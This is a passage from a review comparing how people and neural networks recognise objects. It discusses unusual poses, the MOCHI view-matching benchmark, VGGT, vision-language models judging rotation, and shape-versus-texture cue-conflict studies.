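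The 30 milliseconds can't be attributed to unusual poses alone, because the researchers did not separate pose from clutter and other difficulties. People may need little or no feedback to recognise an object despite ordinary changes of pose. Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly, in *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014), note that the first responses in the inferior temporal cortex are already enough to identify an object despite such changes. They suggest that feedback might help with larger changes.

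Neurons in this area generalise from one view to another, but imperfectly. In *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, one neuron responded strongly to a trumpet and weakly to a motorbike from every angle tested. But across the neurons recorded, responses to the same objects from two different angles had an average correlation of only 0.37.

### Learned features or a model of the object?

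The time the brain takes to recognise an object doesn't show how it does so. The brain may make additional passes over learned features. It has learned from experience that certain combinations of edges, surfaces and parts are associated with stretchers, and each pass would bring an ambiguous picture closer to one consistent interpretation. On this account, the brain doesn't have to work out the stretcher's full three-dimensional shape.

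The rival account is analysis by synthesis, in which the brain uses an internal model of how objects produce images. It guesses an object and a pose, works out what they would look like, compares the result with the actual image, and revises the guess until the two match. In the language of probability:

P(object and pose | image) ∝ P(image | object and pose) × P(object and pose)

The first term on the right is how well the guess accounts for the image, and the second is how likely that object in that pose was before the image appeared. An upturned stretcher is unlikely in advance, but it can still be a more probable guess than a matchstick if it accounts for the image much better.

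Feedback in the brain doesn't show which account is correct. In *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), who come from both camps, point out that a recurrent network can refine its answer without any model of how images arise. A feed-forward network, which passes signals in one direction only, can in principle reproduce the results of analysis by synthesis in a single pass. The researchers suspect that the brain combines the two approaches.

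The accounts lead to different predictions. If people rely on learned features, they should struggle most with views unlike any they have seen, and seeing more views of an object should help. If they fit a 3D model, then given enough time they should recognise a familiar shape from an entirely new angle and also be able to say which way it is facing. Telling them the pose in advance should save time because it narrows the search. They should confuse the object with others that would produce nearly the same image in some other pose.

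Jolicoeur's practice results fit learned features more naturally than 3D models, since people improved only on the objects they had practised. But practice could also improve a 3D model of those objects. The evidence against mental rotation in naming rules out only a model that the brain turns gradually. The brain could instead make a good guess about the pose without turning the model step by step.

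### What do networks have instead of extra time?

A feed-forward image classifier has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of computation for an upturned chair as for an upright one, but larger rotations can still be harder for it. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested vision transformers, a common type of feed-forward network, on Shepard and Metzler's shapes, text and realistic tabletop scenes. The task became harder as the rotation grew more complex and as more of the object was hidden, much as people's reaction times increase. Since these networks don't rotate anything step by step, a steady rise in difficulty with angle doesn't prove that people rotate objects step by step in their minds.

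A recurrent network can use the same layers several times before producing an output. Ollikka and colleagues thought this might help with unusual poses, but knew of no one who had tested a recurrent model on them. No direct test seems to have appeared since.

Tests on other kinds of difficult picture give little sign that recurrence helps networks. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, compared 15 networks, some recurrent and some feed-forward, on objects partly covered, cut away, scrambled or set against clutter. People saw the same kinds of picture for 50 milliseconds, and a mask significantly lowered their accuracy only on the harder ones, as expected if those require recurrent processing. Yet recurrent networks were no more accurate than feed-forward ones once the researchers had accounted for network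 size. The most accurate was VGG16, a large feed-forward network. Fifteen networks are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the recurrent ones ran for only five steps.

It is also hard to know how many steps a recurrent network should take. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) proposes a way to estimate how accuracy changes with more steps, but does not address pose.

Other researchers have tried to give networks something closer to mental rotation. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) uses operations that change a network's internal description of an object in the way that changing the object itself would, and likens them to people imagining a different perspective. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) instead transforms the picture in various ways and gives the most typical-looking version to the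 recognition model. This made CLIP more robust to rotation. Extra computation can therefore help with pose, although this method searches through versions of the picture rather than relying on recurrence.

A VLM can use extra computation by reasoning in text before it answers. It could list the thin legs and the flat surface, guess that the object is a stretcher lying on its side, and check whether that fits the rest of the picture. Ollikka and colleagues' results can't show whether this helps, because they asked the models to answer in one or two words. Unlike looking longer, reasoning longer can't recover details that the model's image encoder has lost, such as the shape of the legs, unless the model can also use software to enlarge or turn the picture and process it again.

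## Can networks tell that two views show the same unfamiliar object?

At least one network can tell that two views show the same unfamiliar object about as well as people can. In a 2026 comparison, the multi-view model VGGT scored 83% and people scored 79%, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. Networks that process each image separately did far worse. Vision-language models have trouble with the related task of judging how far an object has turned between two views.

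Matching two views is a different problem from naming an object. Someone naming an upturned stretcher can draw on all the stretchers they have seen, and one distinctive part may be enough. That knowledge doesn't help with an abstract lump nobody has seen before. When the lump turns, some bumps disappear, others come into view, and the shading changes. The viewer has to work out whether one solid shape could have produced both images. A different lump seen from the same angle may look more like the first image than the original lump does from behind.

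### People and single-image networks

The main test of this ability is MOCHI, a benchmark that Bonnen, Fu and colleagues published in 2024. It has more than 2,000 sets of three images. Two images in each set show one object from different viewpoints, and the third shows a different object. People either picked the odd one out or chose which of two images matched a sample. More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials in total.

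The images come from four collections. The first has colour photographs of familiar objects and of greebles, invented figures that psychologists use as unfamiliar objects. The second has grey animals, chairs, planes and faces on unrelated backgrounds, such as a chair floating above a mountain range. The third shows everyday objects without surface texture, and both objects in a set belong to the same category, so recognising that they are lamps, for example, doesn't help to tell them apart. The fourth consists of computer-generated abstract shapes.

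People scored 78% on average after rescaling for chance, which would be about 85% correct in a three-way choice. Their scores ranged from 40% to 100% across the different kinds of image. They usually took several seconds, and longer on the sets they more often got wrong. Two random halves of the participants found the same sets difficult (a correlation of 0.93).

The networks were several sizes of DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and MAE by filling in missing patches of images. Each network turned each image separately into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The simplest way to get an answer is to pick whichever of the three images has the embedding least similar to the others.

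Suppose that A and A′ are two views of one lamp, and B is another lamp seen from the same side as A. The similarities might be 0.62 for A and A′, 0.71 for A and B, and 0.55 for A′ and B. The average similarity of each image to the other two is then:

- A: (0.62 + 0.71) / 2 = 0.665
- A′: (0.62 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.585
- B: (0.71 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.630

A′ has the lowest average, so the network wrongly answers A′. The network's embeddings reflect the direction the lamp faces more than which lamp it is. If the similarity between A and A′ had been 0.75, B would have had the lowest average and the answer would have been right.

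Even with a probe trained to tell "same object" from "different object", the largest DINOv2 model scored only 44%. The CLIP models scored between 23% and 33%, and MAE performed at chance. Making DINOv2 thirteen times larger raised its score by only about 11 percentage points.

The gap between people and networks depended heavily on the images. DINOv2 came close to people on animals, planes and pairs of objects that looked very different, but fell to about chance on familiar objects that looked alike. It did nearly as well as people on one group of abstract shapes and failed on another, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain its failures.

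As with unusual poses, people's advantage seems to depend on having time to look. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw the images for less than 100 milliseconds did about as well as vision models. People with damage to the brain structures that combine successive glances also performed like the models. In an eye-tracking experiment for MOCHI, different people looked at similar parts of each object, but the parts that DINOv2 weighted most heavily matched people's gaze no better than chance.

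### A network trained on several views

VGGT learned to recover camera positions and depth from sets of 2 to 24 images of the same scene, and to find where selected points in one image reappeared in the others. It was trained to match correct values from depth sensors, rendering software or reconstructions from photographs. Recovering camera positions is relevant to matching objects because working out where two cameras stood is hard without finding the points their images share.

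VGGT also learned to estimate how reliable its depth predictions were. Leaving out a term that compares neighbouring pixels, the quantity that training minimised for each pixel was:

loss = confidence × error − α × log(confidence)

Here α is a fixed positive number. High confidence increases the loss when the error is large, while the second term increases the loss when confidence is low, whatever the error. For a given error, the loss is lowest when confidence equals α / error, so a pixel with a typical error of 0.1 should get ten times the confidence of a pixel with a typical error of 1.

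A second view of the same chair helps VGGT estimate depth much more than a view of a different chair does, so Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa could use the model's confidence to pick the odd one out.

On MOCHI, VGGT scored 83.0%, people 78.9% and DINOv2-Large 28.5%. VGGT and people did not differ significantly across 21 kinds of image (p = 0.11). This doesn't prove that they are equally good, but with VGGT averaging higher, there is no sign that people are better. VGGT did about as well as people on both abstract shapes and familiar objects.

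Part of DINOv2's deficit comes from comparing its embeddings directly. The probe in the 2024 study had raised the same model's score to 40%, which is still only about half of VGGT's.

Better image features are unlikely to explain VGGT's lead, because VGGT uses DINOv2-Large to encode the images. It then processes the images together in 24 pairs of layers, which alternate between working within each image and across all of them. DINOv2's output therefore probably contains more information about shape than a direct comparison can extract. Multi-view training doesn't guarantee a high score, though, since none of the three other multi-view models tested, DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, reached the human level.

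### Does VGGT find the same objects difficult?

The sets of images that were difficult for VGGT tended to be difficult for people too. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa measured how much more confident VGGT was about the pair it treated as matching than about the other two pairs, and sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5% in the group with the largest. Across the groups, the correlation between VGGT's margin and human accuracy was 0.83.

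The researchers also looked for the layer from which VGGT's internal activity pointed to the right answer and kept doing so in all later layers. People took about 3.2 seconds to respond when this layer was early and up to 4.2 seconds when it was late. Each extra layer was associated with about 31 milliseconds of additional human response time (correlation 0.80).

Both correlations are between group averages, which leave out most of the variation between trials. Once the researchers accounted for VGGT's confidence, the correlation between its solution layer and people's response times was only 0.16. This is still strong evidence of a relationship because there were so many trials, but the layer poorly predicts how long people will take on any one trial.

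The correlations also don't show that VGGT and people use the same method. A set with two very similar objects could be hard for any method, and Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa accept that the similar timing may reflect this difficulty rather than a shared solution. People also move their eyes back and forth between the images, while VGGT processes them in a single pass.

Some evidence suggests that VGGT does this by finding corresponding points on the object's surface in the two views. The researchers selected points on an object in one image and examined which parts of the second image VGGT linked to them. In the middle layers, VGGT linked each point mainly to the same part of the object, even though that part had moved. The researchers chose the points by hand and showed only a few examples, so it is unclear how general this is.

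### Do networks lack 3D shape?

VGGT's score is strong evidence against the general claim that neural networks can't perceive 3D shape. The claim is still reasonable for DINOv2, CLIP and MAE, at least when they process the images one at a time.

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa also argue that their result supports empiricist theories, in which people learn to perceive objects from general experience rather than relying on built-in knowledge about objects. VGGT shows that such learning is possible without components designed specifically for objects. But its training differed from a child's experience because it included correct depths, and Wang, Chen and colleagues list synthetic scenes and artist-made 3D models among the training data.

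It is also unclear how well VGGT detects that two images have nothing in common. In *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026) gave VGGT and three similar models photographs of unrelated places, repeated copies of one photograph, and random noise. The models produced dense 3D reconstructions even though none of these inputs showed a real scene from more than one viewpoint.

Paul and colleagues then tested nine ways of using VGGT to score how consistent a set of images is. They made sets of between 3 and 21 photographs and replaced one photograph in each with a view of somewhere else. With three photographs, this is much like an odd-one-out trial. A good measure should score these sets as less consistent than sets from a single scene. The worst measure did so at 14% of the set sizes and the best at 71%. Eight of the nine measures also scored pure noise as more consistent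 than real photographs. VGGT is only part of the problem, because the measures also used DINOv2 features, which barely distinguish one patch of noise from another.

VGGT can fail in these ways and still succeed on MOCHI. Every MOCHI trial contains exactly one matching pair, so VGGT's confidence only has to be higher for that pair than for the other two. Its answer could be right even if its confidence were far too high for all three. Someone who wonders whether two photographs show the same object has no guarantee that there is a match. A fairer test of that situation would show people and VGGT two images at a time and ask whether they show the same object.

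### Matching places

People can also match two views of a place. Kong, Bonnen and Epstein (2025), in *Evaluating view-invariant place recognition in humans and machines*, made an odd-one-out test from 1,260 Google Maps panoramas of New York City. Two images showed different directions from the same spot, and the third came from another spot. Each image covered 90 degrees, so views 90 degrees apart did not overlap. To match them, a person would have to use clues such as building style, street width or the weather.

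Ninety people took the test online, with up to ten seconds for each problem. The researchers compared them with DINOv2 and ResNet-18, a small image classifier, using the similarity of the networks' embeddings. People were significantly more accurate than both networks when the views were 60 or 90 degrees apart. Problems that were hard for people tended to be hard for ResNet-18 too (the correlation was 0.65), but people's accuracy fell less on the hardest ones.

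The size of people's lead over ResNet-18 depends on how the researchers chose the problems. For each angle, they picked 50 problems, spread evenly from those that were easy for ResNet-18 to those it nearly always got wrong. A random sample could have contained fewer of the hardest problems, where people had most of their advantage. This matters less for the comparison with DINOv2, because the researchers did not use its results to choose the problems.

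Kong and colleagues did not test a multi-view model, which might have done better. *Emergent Extreme-View Geometry in 3D Foundation Models* (Zhang, Tung and colleagues, 2026) found that such models can partly infer how non-overlapping views fit together, though they were not trained on such views. *UniPR-3D* (2025) describes a place-recognition system built on VGGT that achieves state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. Neither result shows how VGGT would compare with people on the New York images, where its tendency to join unrelated scenes could seriously hurt its performance.

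### Judging how far something has turned

The word "viewpoint" can refer to at least three abilities: naming an object seen from an odd angle, matching two views of the same object, and judging how far an object has turned. A network can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, VGGT can match shapes but doesn't output names, while many VLMs name everyday objects well but can't judge how far the objects have turned.

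In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the third ability with photographs of 73 products on a turntable. They left out objects such as round vases, which look the same from every side. They tested nine open VLMs and three from OpenAI, and five people answered a sample of the same questions.

| Question | Chance | Nine open VLMs, average | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
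| Has the object rotated? | 50.0% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Which image shows a named side, such as the left? | 33.3% | 49.9% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Was the turn less than, equal to or more than 90 degrees? | 33.3% | 37.1% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 39.2% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Which of nine angles was it? | 11.1% | 19.6% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Which of two pairs shows the larger turn, or are they equal? | 33.3% | 39.4% | 56.4% | 72.1% |
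| Which image shows the object after a stated turn? | 25.0% | 28.5% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

The open models usually noticed that an object had rotated, but they were barely above chance at judging whether it had turned more or less than 90 degrees. When the object had not rotated, the two images were the same photograph, so a model could answer the first question correctly by noticing any difference between them. A score of 84.2% on that question is therefore weak evidence that the models understand rotation.

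GPT-5.4 did better than the open models on most of these questions but was still close to chance on the 90-degree question. It came out in March 2026 and stronger models have followed, so these scores may understate what the best VLMs can now do.

The models also made different mistakes from people on exact angles. People were right only 56.5% of the time, but when they were wrong they usually chose a nearby angle, such as 45 degrees instead of 30. In the three open models examined closely, 92% to nearly 100% of answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees, although the correct answer was one of these only a third of the time. The models favoured the same three angles even when they received no images, so the bias comes largely from the text of the question, not the objects.

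The models evidently fail to use some of the information they encode. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained probes to read the size of the turn from each of the three models' activity just before it answered. For small, medium and large turns, the probes beat the models' own answers by 17 to 19 points, after rescaling for chance. The researchers then trained a small decoder to estimate the size of the turn from each model's image encoder, and gave this estimate to the model as text. On the same question, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 66.7% for one model and by similar amounts for the other two, but all three remained well below people's 88.9%. Asking the models to reason step by step had little effect on two of them and made the third worse.

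### Predicting a turn and tracking the camera

A viewer who understands rotation should also be able to predict its result. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, asked nine open VLMs what an image would show after a half-turn. Many of the images contained short strings that can still be read upside down, such as 86, which becomes 98. Six of the models read more than 90% of the strings correctly in both orientations, but when shown only the original image, none of the nine correctly predicted more than 6.14% of the rotated strings.

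Models that received the strings as typed text, with no image, also had trouble predicting the result, so this failure isn't purely visual. They may have lacked a reliable way to work through the half-turn, which requires reversing the order of the characters and turning each one.

The researchers also used 68 pictures whose meaning changes when they are turned upside down. The best model predicted the new meaning 26% of the time. When the models had to choose the rotated version from four images, they scored between 18% and 26%, so none did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

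In *Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the camera moved instead of the object. The image pairs came from indoor videos in which the camera moved around something while keeping it in the centre. The observer had to choose between two descriptions of the movement. The score was macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to both possible answers, and chance was 0.50.

People scored 0.91, though this figure is rough because it comes from only 40 examples. GPT-5 scored far lower, with 0.66 on one set of videos and 0.64 on the other. Most of the other VLMs were near chance. Swapping the two images reversed the correct answer, but GPT-5's answer reversed only 59.7% of the time. Random answers would reverse half the time.

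GPT-5 did much better when the camera made only one kind of movement, averaging 0.90. The exception was roll, in which the camera tilts sideways like a head leaning towards a shoulder, where it scored 0.46. Deng and colleagues suspect that VLMs rely on simple shifts across the image. When a camera moves right, everything in the picture moves left, but when it rolls, different parts of the picture move in different directions.

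The images contained enough information for a much better score. LoFTR, a network that finds matching points in two images without naming the objects in them, scored 0.99 and 0.92 on the two sets of videos when the researchers combined it with a standard geometric calculation.

VGGT can also estimate camera movement, which it was trained to do. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested it on property videos from a collection it had not trained on. It scored 85.3 out of 100 for the accuracy of its camera positions and directions, and the best earlier method scored 78.9. An object turning in front of a plain background looks much the same as a camera circling the object, so VGGT might also do well on the turntable photographs. Neural networks can therefore measure a change of viewpoint accurately, even though the VLMs in these tests seldom described it correctly.

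## Do networks rely on outline, shading and texture as people do?

People can recognise most everyday objects from the outline alone, and shading helps them mainly when the outline is hard to read. Image classifiers do much worse than people with only an outline, gain more from shading, and are more easily misled by texture. In a 2026 experiment with misleading textures and no shading, students correctly named an object's shape 87% of the time, while five classifiers averaged 35%. Still, four of the five classifiers followed shape more often than texture, which a well-known claim from 2018 would not predict.

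Testing Ollikka and colleagues' guess about the stretcher would require pictures that change an object's texture but not its structure. Researchers had been making such pictures for several years.

### Setting shape against texture

In an ordinary photograph of an elephant, the outline and the grey, wrinkled skin suggest the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the observer used. Psychologists call it a cue conflict when the two suggest different answers, as in a picture of an elephant's outline filled with the pattern of a butterfly's wing. An observer who answers "elephant" has followed the shape, and one who answers "butterfly" has followed the texture.

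Texture bias is the share of correct shape-or-texture answers that follow texture:

texture bias = texture answers / (texture answers + shape answers)

Suppose a network classifies 100 of these pictures. It labels 35 by shape, 27 by texture, and the other 38 as something else, such as a mug. Its texture bias is 27 / (27 + 35), or about 44%. A texture bias above 50% means the network labels more pictures by texture than by shape.

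Texture bias is calculated only from answers that name a picture's shape or its texture, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises shapes. Given 100 pictures, a network that names the shape in 90 and the texture in 10 has a texture bias of 10%. So does a network that names the shape in nine, the texture in one, and neither in the other 90.

Two groups made this kind of test well known in 2018. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled silhouettes with the texture of a different object. When they gave a teapot the surface of a golf ball, the networks classified it by its surface. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same line of research, reports that the networks also did badly on glass ornaments and animal silhouettes and could not classify outline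 drawings at all. Baker and colleagues concluded that texture was as strong a cue as shape for these networks. Geirhos and colleagues made a stronger claim in the title of their 2018 paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are a common type of image classifier.) One of their pictures showed a cat with elephant skin.

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that both kinds of picture had a drawback. Traces of the cat's own eyes and face still showed through the elephant skin. Filling a silhouette removes every trace of the original surface, including the shading that shows where it curves. If networks need that shading to recognise a shape, they could look more dependent on texture than they are.

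### Five classifiers and 125 students

To separate shading from texture, Cutler and colleagues started from 3D models instead of photographs. They took ten models in each of ten categories from ShapeNet, a collection of digital 3D objects. Five categories were animals (fish, elephant, butterfly, bird and bear) and five were manufactured objects (helmet, mailbox, bathtub, mug and phone). They made images of each model, in white against black, from 12 directions 30 degrees apart. They then combined each of the 1,200 images with 100 textures, ten from each category, to make 120,000 pictures.

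The researchers kept the shading by multiplying the texture's colour at each point by the brightness of the white model there. Where a fold in the elephant's side was half as bright as the rest, the orange of the butterfly's wing also became half as bright. For a second set of 120,000 pictures, they treated every point inside the outline as equally bright, which removed the shading and the shadows that one part of the object cast on another.

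The researchers tested three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and SWIN. ViT can compare patches from anywhere in the image, while SWIN compares only patches within a limited window. ViT had also trained on about 300 times as many images. All three designs date from 2021 or earlier, so the results don't show how the best models of 2026 would do.

The people were 125 students at Loyola University Chicago. They first named the shape in 160 pictures by pressing one of ten keys, and then named the texture in another 160. Half the pictures in each block had shading. The students never saw an object with a texture from its own category.

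| Observer | Shape, no shading | Shape, with shading | Texture, no shading | Texture, with shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 92% | 56% | about 58% |
| Five classifiers, average | 35% | 46% | 27% | 19% |

Shading raised the classifiers' shape score by 11 percentage points and lowered their texture score by 8, so their average texture bias fell from 44% to 30%. People became slightly better at naming the texture when shading was present. This suggests that the classifiers' texture score probably fell because shading made the shape compete more strongly with the texture, rather than because it made the textures harder to recognise.

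People and classifiers did slightly different tasks. The students knew whether to name the shape or the texture, while the classifiers produced their usual scores and the researchers took the highest among the ten categories. Cutler and colleagues reply that even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer, the classifiers would have averaged only about 62%, and none of the five would have reached people's 87%.

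That is a good reply on accuracy, but it doesn't show how strongly people prefer shape. Applying the texture-bias formula to the students' scores gives 56 / (56 + 87), or 39%, but this can't be compared with the classifiers' 44% because the students were answering two separate questions. To measure their preference, an experimenter would have to show them the butterfly-patterned elephant and just ask what it was.

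The scoring may have lowered the classifiers' accuracy. ImageNet's labels are narrower than the ten categories, so Cutler and colleagues added up the probabilities of the labels in each category. "Fish" had 11 labels and "mug" had one, so a classifier that was unsure and spread its probability evenly across the labels would answer "fish". Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann avoided this problem in their own work by averaging the probabilities instead.

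Pictures whose shape and texture matched, such as an elephant with elephant skin, may also have helped the classifiers. They made up a tenth of the set because every shape was combined with every texture. Cutler and colleagues don't mention removing them from the classifiers' test. If they stayed in, the classifiers probably scored below 35% on the pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. Neither problem is likely to explain the 52-point gap.

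Viewing time matters too. The students were told to respond as quickly as they could without losing accuracy, and no mask cut their viewing short. People might lose much of their advantage if they saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, as they did with rotated objects. Cutler and colleagues cite some research suggesting that people rely mainly on texture when they have to recognise objects extremely quickly.

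### Does shading show people the solid shape?

In a second experiment, 131 students, including the original 125, named only the shape. The researchers had sorted the views by hand. They called a view canonical if the object faced the viewer or appeared in profile, and noncanonical if it faced away, which often hid its most distinctive features. About two thirds of the views were canonical.

Shading made no significant difference to people on canonical views, where they scored 95% with or without it. On noncanonical views, it raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. In contrast, shading helped all five classifiers more on canonical views, where it raised their accuracy by an average of 12 points, compared with 8 points on noncanonical ones.

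Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's 3D structure. An elephant seen from behind has an ambiguous outline, but shading can show that its body bulges towards the viewer and that one leg stands in front of another. The researchers think that classifiers treat shading as one more surface pattern. Such patterns would be most useful from familiar angles, because more of the training photographs were taken from those angles.

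If this is right, it supports the idea that people fit some kind of 3D model to an image instead of relying only on learned features. But there are several reasons for doubt.

One possible explanation is that people had little room to improve on canonical views. With shading, accuracy on noncanonical views rose from 85% to 94%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.8. If shading multiplied the odds by the same factor from every angle, it would raise a score of 95% to only about 98%. And if most of the errors in the remaining 5% of trials came from pressing the wrong one of the ten keys, shading could not have prevented them. People might have benefited from shading on canonical views too if the pictures had been harder or the viewing time shorter.

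The division into canonical and noncanonical views also works poorly for pictures without shading. An elephant's front view counts as canonical and its rear view as noncanonical, but the two outlines are mirror images if the camera was level with the elephant and far enough away. People probably did better on canonical outlines mainly because that group also included profiles, which show an elephant's trunk and legs clearly. Comparing only front and rear views would be a cleaner test of what shading adds when an object is seen from behind.

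The classifiers' results may also have a simpler explanation. Shading can bring out an elephant's trunk, tusks and eyes in a front view, but a rear view has fewer distinctive features. A classifier could therefore gain less from shading on rear views even if it used shading the same way from every angle.

### What changed when a network trained on shapes?

The classifiers' low scores could mean that they failed to extract the shape, or that they extracted it and gave it too little weight. To find out which, Cutler and colleagues fine-tuned ViT (trained it further) on a new task, sorting the shaded pictures into the ten categories by shape. The textures were no help because each one appeared on every kind of object.

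In one version, the researchers let the whole network change. In another, they retrained only its final layer, which turns the features that ViT has already extracted into an answer. This works much like a probe. They tried each version with all the views and with canonical views only. The table shows what happened when ViT trained only on canonical views:

| Observer | Canonical, shaded | Noncanonical, shaded | Canonical, no shading | Noncanonical, no shading |
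|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 94% | 95% | 85% |
| ViT, whole network retrained | over 97% | 99.3% | over 97% | 97.2% |
| ViT, final layer retrained | 97.8% | 92.4% | 85.6% | 77.9% |

The fully retrained ViT did better than people on noncanonical views, by about 5 points with shading and 12 without, although its retraining had included no such views. The retraining had also used only shaded pictures, so both the viewpoint and the lack of shading were new to it in the unshaded rear views.

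However, the training and test pictures showed the same 100 models, as did the fifth of the pictures that Cutler and colleagues kept back to check the training. The network may have learned to recognise these ten elephants without getting better at recognising elephants in general. In Alcorn and colleagues' study, extra training on certain vehicles did little to improve recognition of other vehicles of the same type. A fairer comparison with people would train ViT on eight of the elephants and test it on the other two.

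The result is even less surprising if the camera was level, because a network that had learned the outlines of the front views had then already learned the rear outlines as mirror images. Cutler and colleagues suggest that ViT may have learned to ignore everything except the outline, which would explain why it needed neither shading nor practice with rear views.

Retraining only the final layer gives clearer evidence of what ViT had already extracted. ViT originally named 62% of the shaded shapes correctly. With a new final layer, it reached 97.7% after training on all views and 95.1% after training on canonical views only. Its features had not changed, so they must already have contained enough information to tell most of these shapes apart. At least for these 100 models, much of ViT's original difficulty lay in how it used that information. Without shading, the new final layer was only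 about 82 to 83% accurate, so it relied partly on shading.

The final-layer results also weaken the argument about 3D structure. After training only on canonical views, ViT gained 12.2 points of accuracy from shading on canonical views and 14.5 on noncanonical ones. People also gained more on noncanonical views, which Cutler and colleagues had treated as a sign that people infer 3D structure. ViT showed the pattern less strongly than people did, but it did so with no change to the features it extracted. Either those features already included something about 3D structure, or the pattern can arise without it. Cutler and colleagues doubt that this training made ViT more humanlike, because people show the pattern without special training.

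They also consider whether shading might contain more useful information when an object faces away, so that people could benefit from it without working out any 3D structure. They reject this explanation because the fully retrained ViT did about equally well on noncanonical views with and without shading. But the network scored 97% or more on models it had already trained on, which left little room for shading to help, just as there was little room for it to help people on canonical views. A stronger test would give the elephant shading from a different solid shape. If people use shading to infer structure, the wrong shading should mislead them more than an equally strong pattern that doesn't suggest any solid shape.

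### Testing one cue at a time

Images with conflicting cues show which cue has more influence, but not how useful each one is alone. In an *iScience* study, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues separated the cues. They compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods, according to the Swiss news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026).

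The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, which kept only the overall shape. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. A third kind filled the frame with rows of many small objects, which kept the internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

None of the networks fully reproduced people's pattern of success and failure across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a German account of the study, gives the example of cats that were classified as a "crossword puzzle". "Crossword puzzle" is one of ImageNet's labels, which makes the answer less strange than it sounds.

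The study covers far more networks than the five that Cutler and colleagues tested, so the failure on silhouettes is unlikely to be specific to one design. Südostschweiz attributes the failure to the networks' reliance on local details and textures. That is plausible, but poor performance on silhouettes doesn't prove it, because a network might do badly simply because its training photographs contained few solid black shapes. The texture-only pictures are a better test, since a network that relies on texture should do relatively well on them. The news report doesn't give separate scores for the three kinds of picture, so it doesn't show how large the networks' disadvantage was or whether they had any advantage on textures.

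In Athreya and Malladi's study, by contrast, most models named silhouettes more accurately than people did, so people aren't always better at recognising them. The two studies used different pictures and models, and a trained probe may have helped some of Athreya and Malladi's networks. The studies agree more closely that high accuracy doesn't make a network's pattern of errors humanlike.

### How much of the 2018 claim survives?

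Networks do not always recognise objects mainly by texture. In Cutler and colleagues' test, all five classifiers named more shapes than textures with shading, and all but SWIN did so even without it. ViT had the lowest texture bias, perhaps because it can compare distant parts of an image or because it had trained on many more images.

Progress since 2018 can't fully explain the change. ResNet-50, a design older than both 2018 papers, had a texture bias of 44% without shading and 31% with it after ordinary ImageNet training. The two versions whose training was meant to reduce reliance on texture scored only slightly lower. The pictures probably matter a great deal. A single object on a black background has an unusually clear outline, which may make its shape easier to pick out than in the earlier tests.

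Some of the textures may also have been poor clues. Leopard fur is distinctive, but it is hard to say what texture a mug or a bathtub should have. Half of Cutler and colleagues' categories were manufactured objects, and the students identified only 56% of the unshaded textures even when trying to. A classifier that follows shape when the competing texture is unrecognisable may still follow a texture as distinctive as elephant skin. The texture bias of 44% therefore depends on this set of pictures as well as on the networks, and can't be compared directly with a figure from another set.

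The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, that a misleading texture affects image classifiers much more than people. When the pictures had no shading, the classifiers gave the texture's category 27% of the time. People who were trying to name the shape were wrong only 13% of the time, so they can't have given the texture's category more often than that.

Texture may be useful to classifiers because ImageNet requires them to tell a silky terrier from a soft-coated wheaten terrier, breeds with similar shapes but different coats. Cutler and colleagues note that people also use texture more for fine distinctions like these, and for specialised tasks such as reading medical images. Their experiment tested only broad categories, which people recognise mostly by shape, so a test with dog breeds might show a smaller difference between people and networks.

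Researchers still disagree about how to describe the networks' preference (Kayyam, 2026, *CNNs Don't See Shape*), partly because "shape" can mean more than one thing. A classifier that answers "elephant" may have responded to the arrangement of the whole animal, or only to a curved piece of outline that resembles a trunk. A cue-conflict test counts both as shape answers.

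## Do networks notice how the parts of an object are arranged?

Some neural networks are almost as sensitive as people to how an object's parts are arranged, but many image classifiers respond mainly to the parts themselves. In a 2025 test with pairs of animal pictures made from identical pieces, two of the strongest networks recognised both animals in 78% of the pairs, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier, did so in 17%.

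The arrangement of an object's parts is its configural shape. A network can do well on a cue-conflict test without using configural shape, because an ear or a paw alone can be enough to identify a cat, wherever it appears in the picture. Such a network might still label the picture "cat" if someone moved the ears to the end of the tail.

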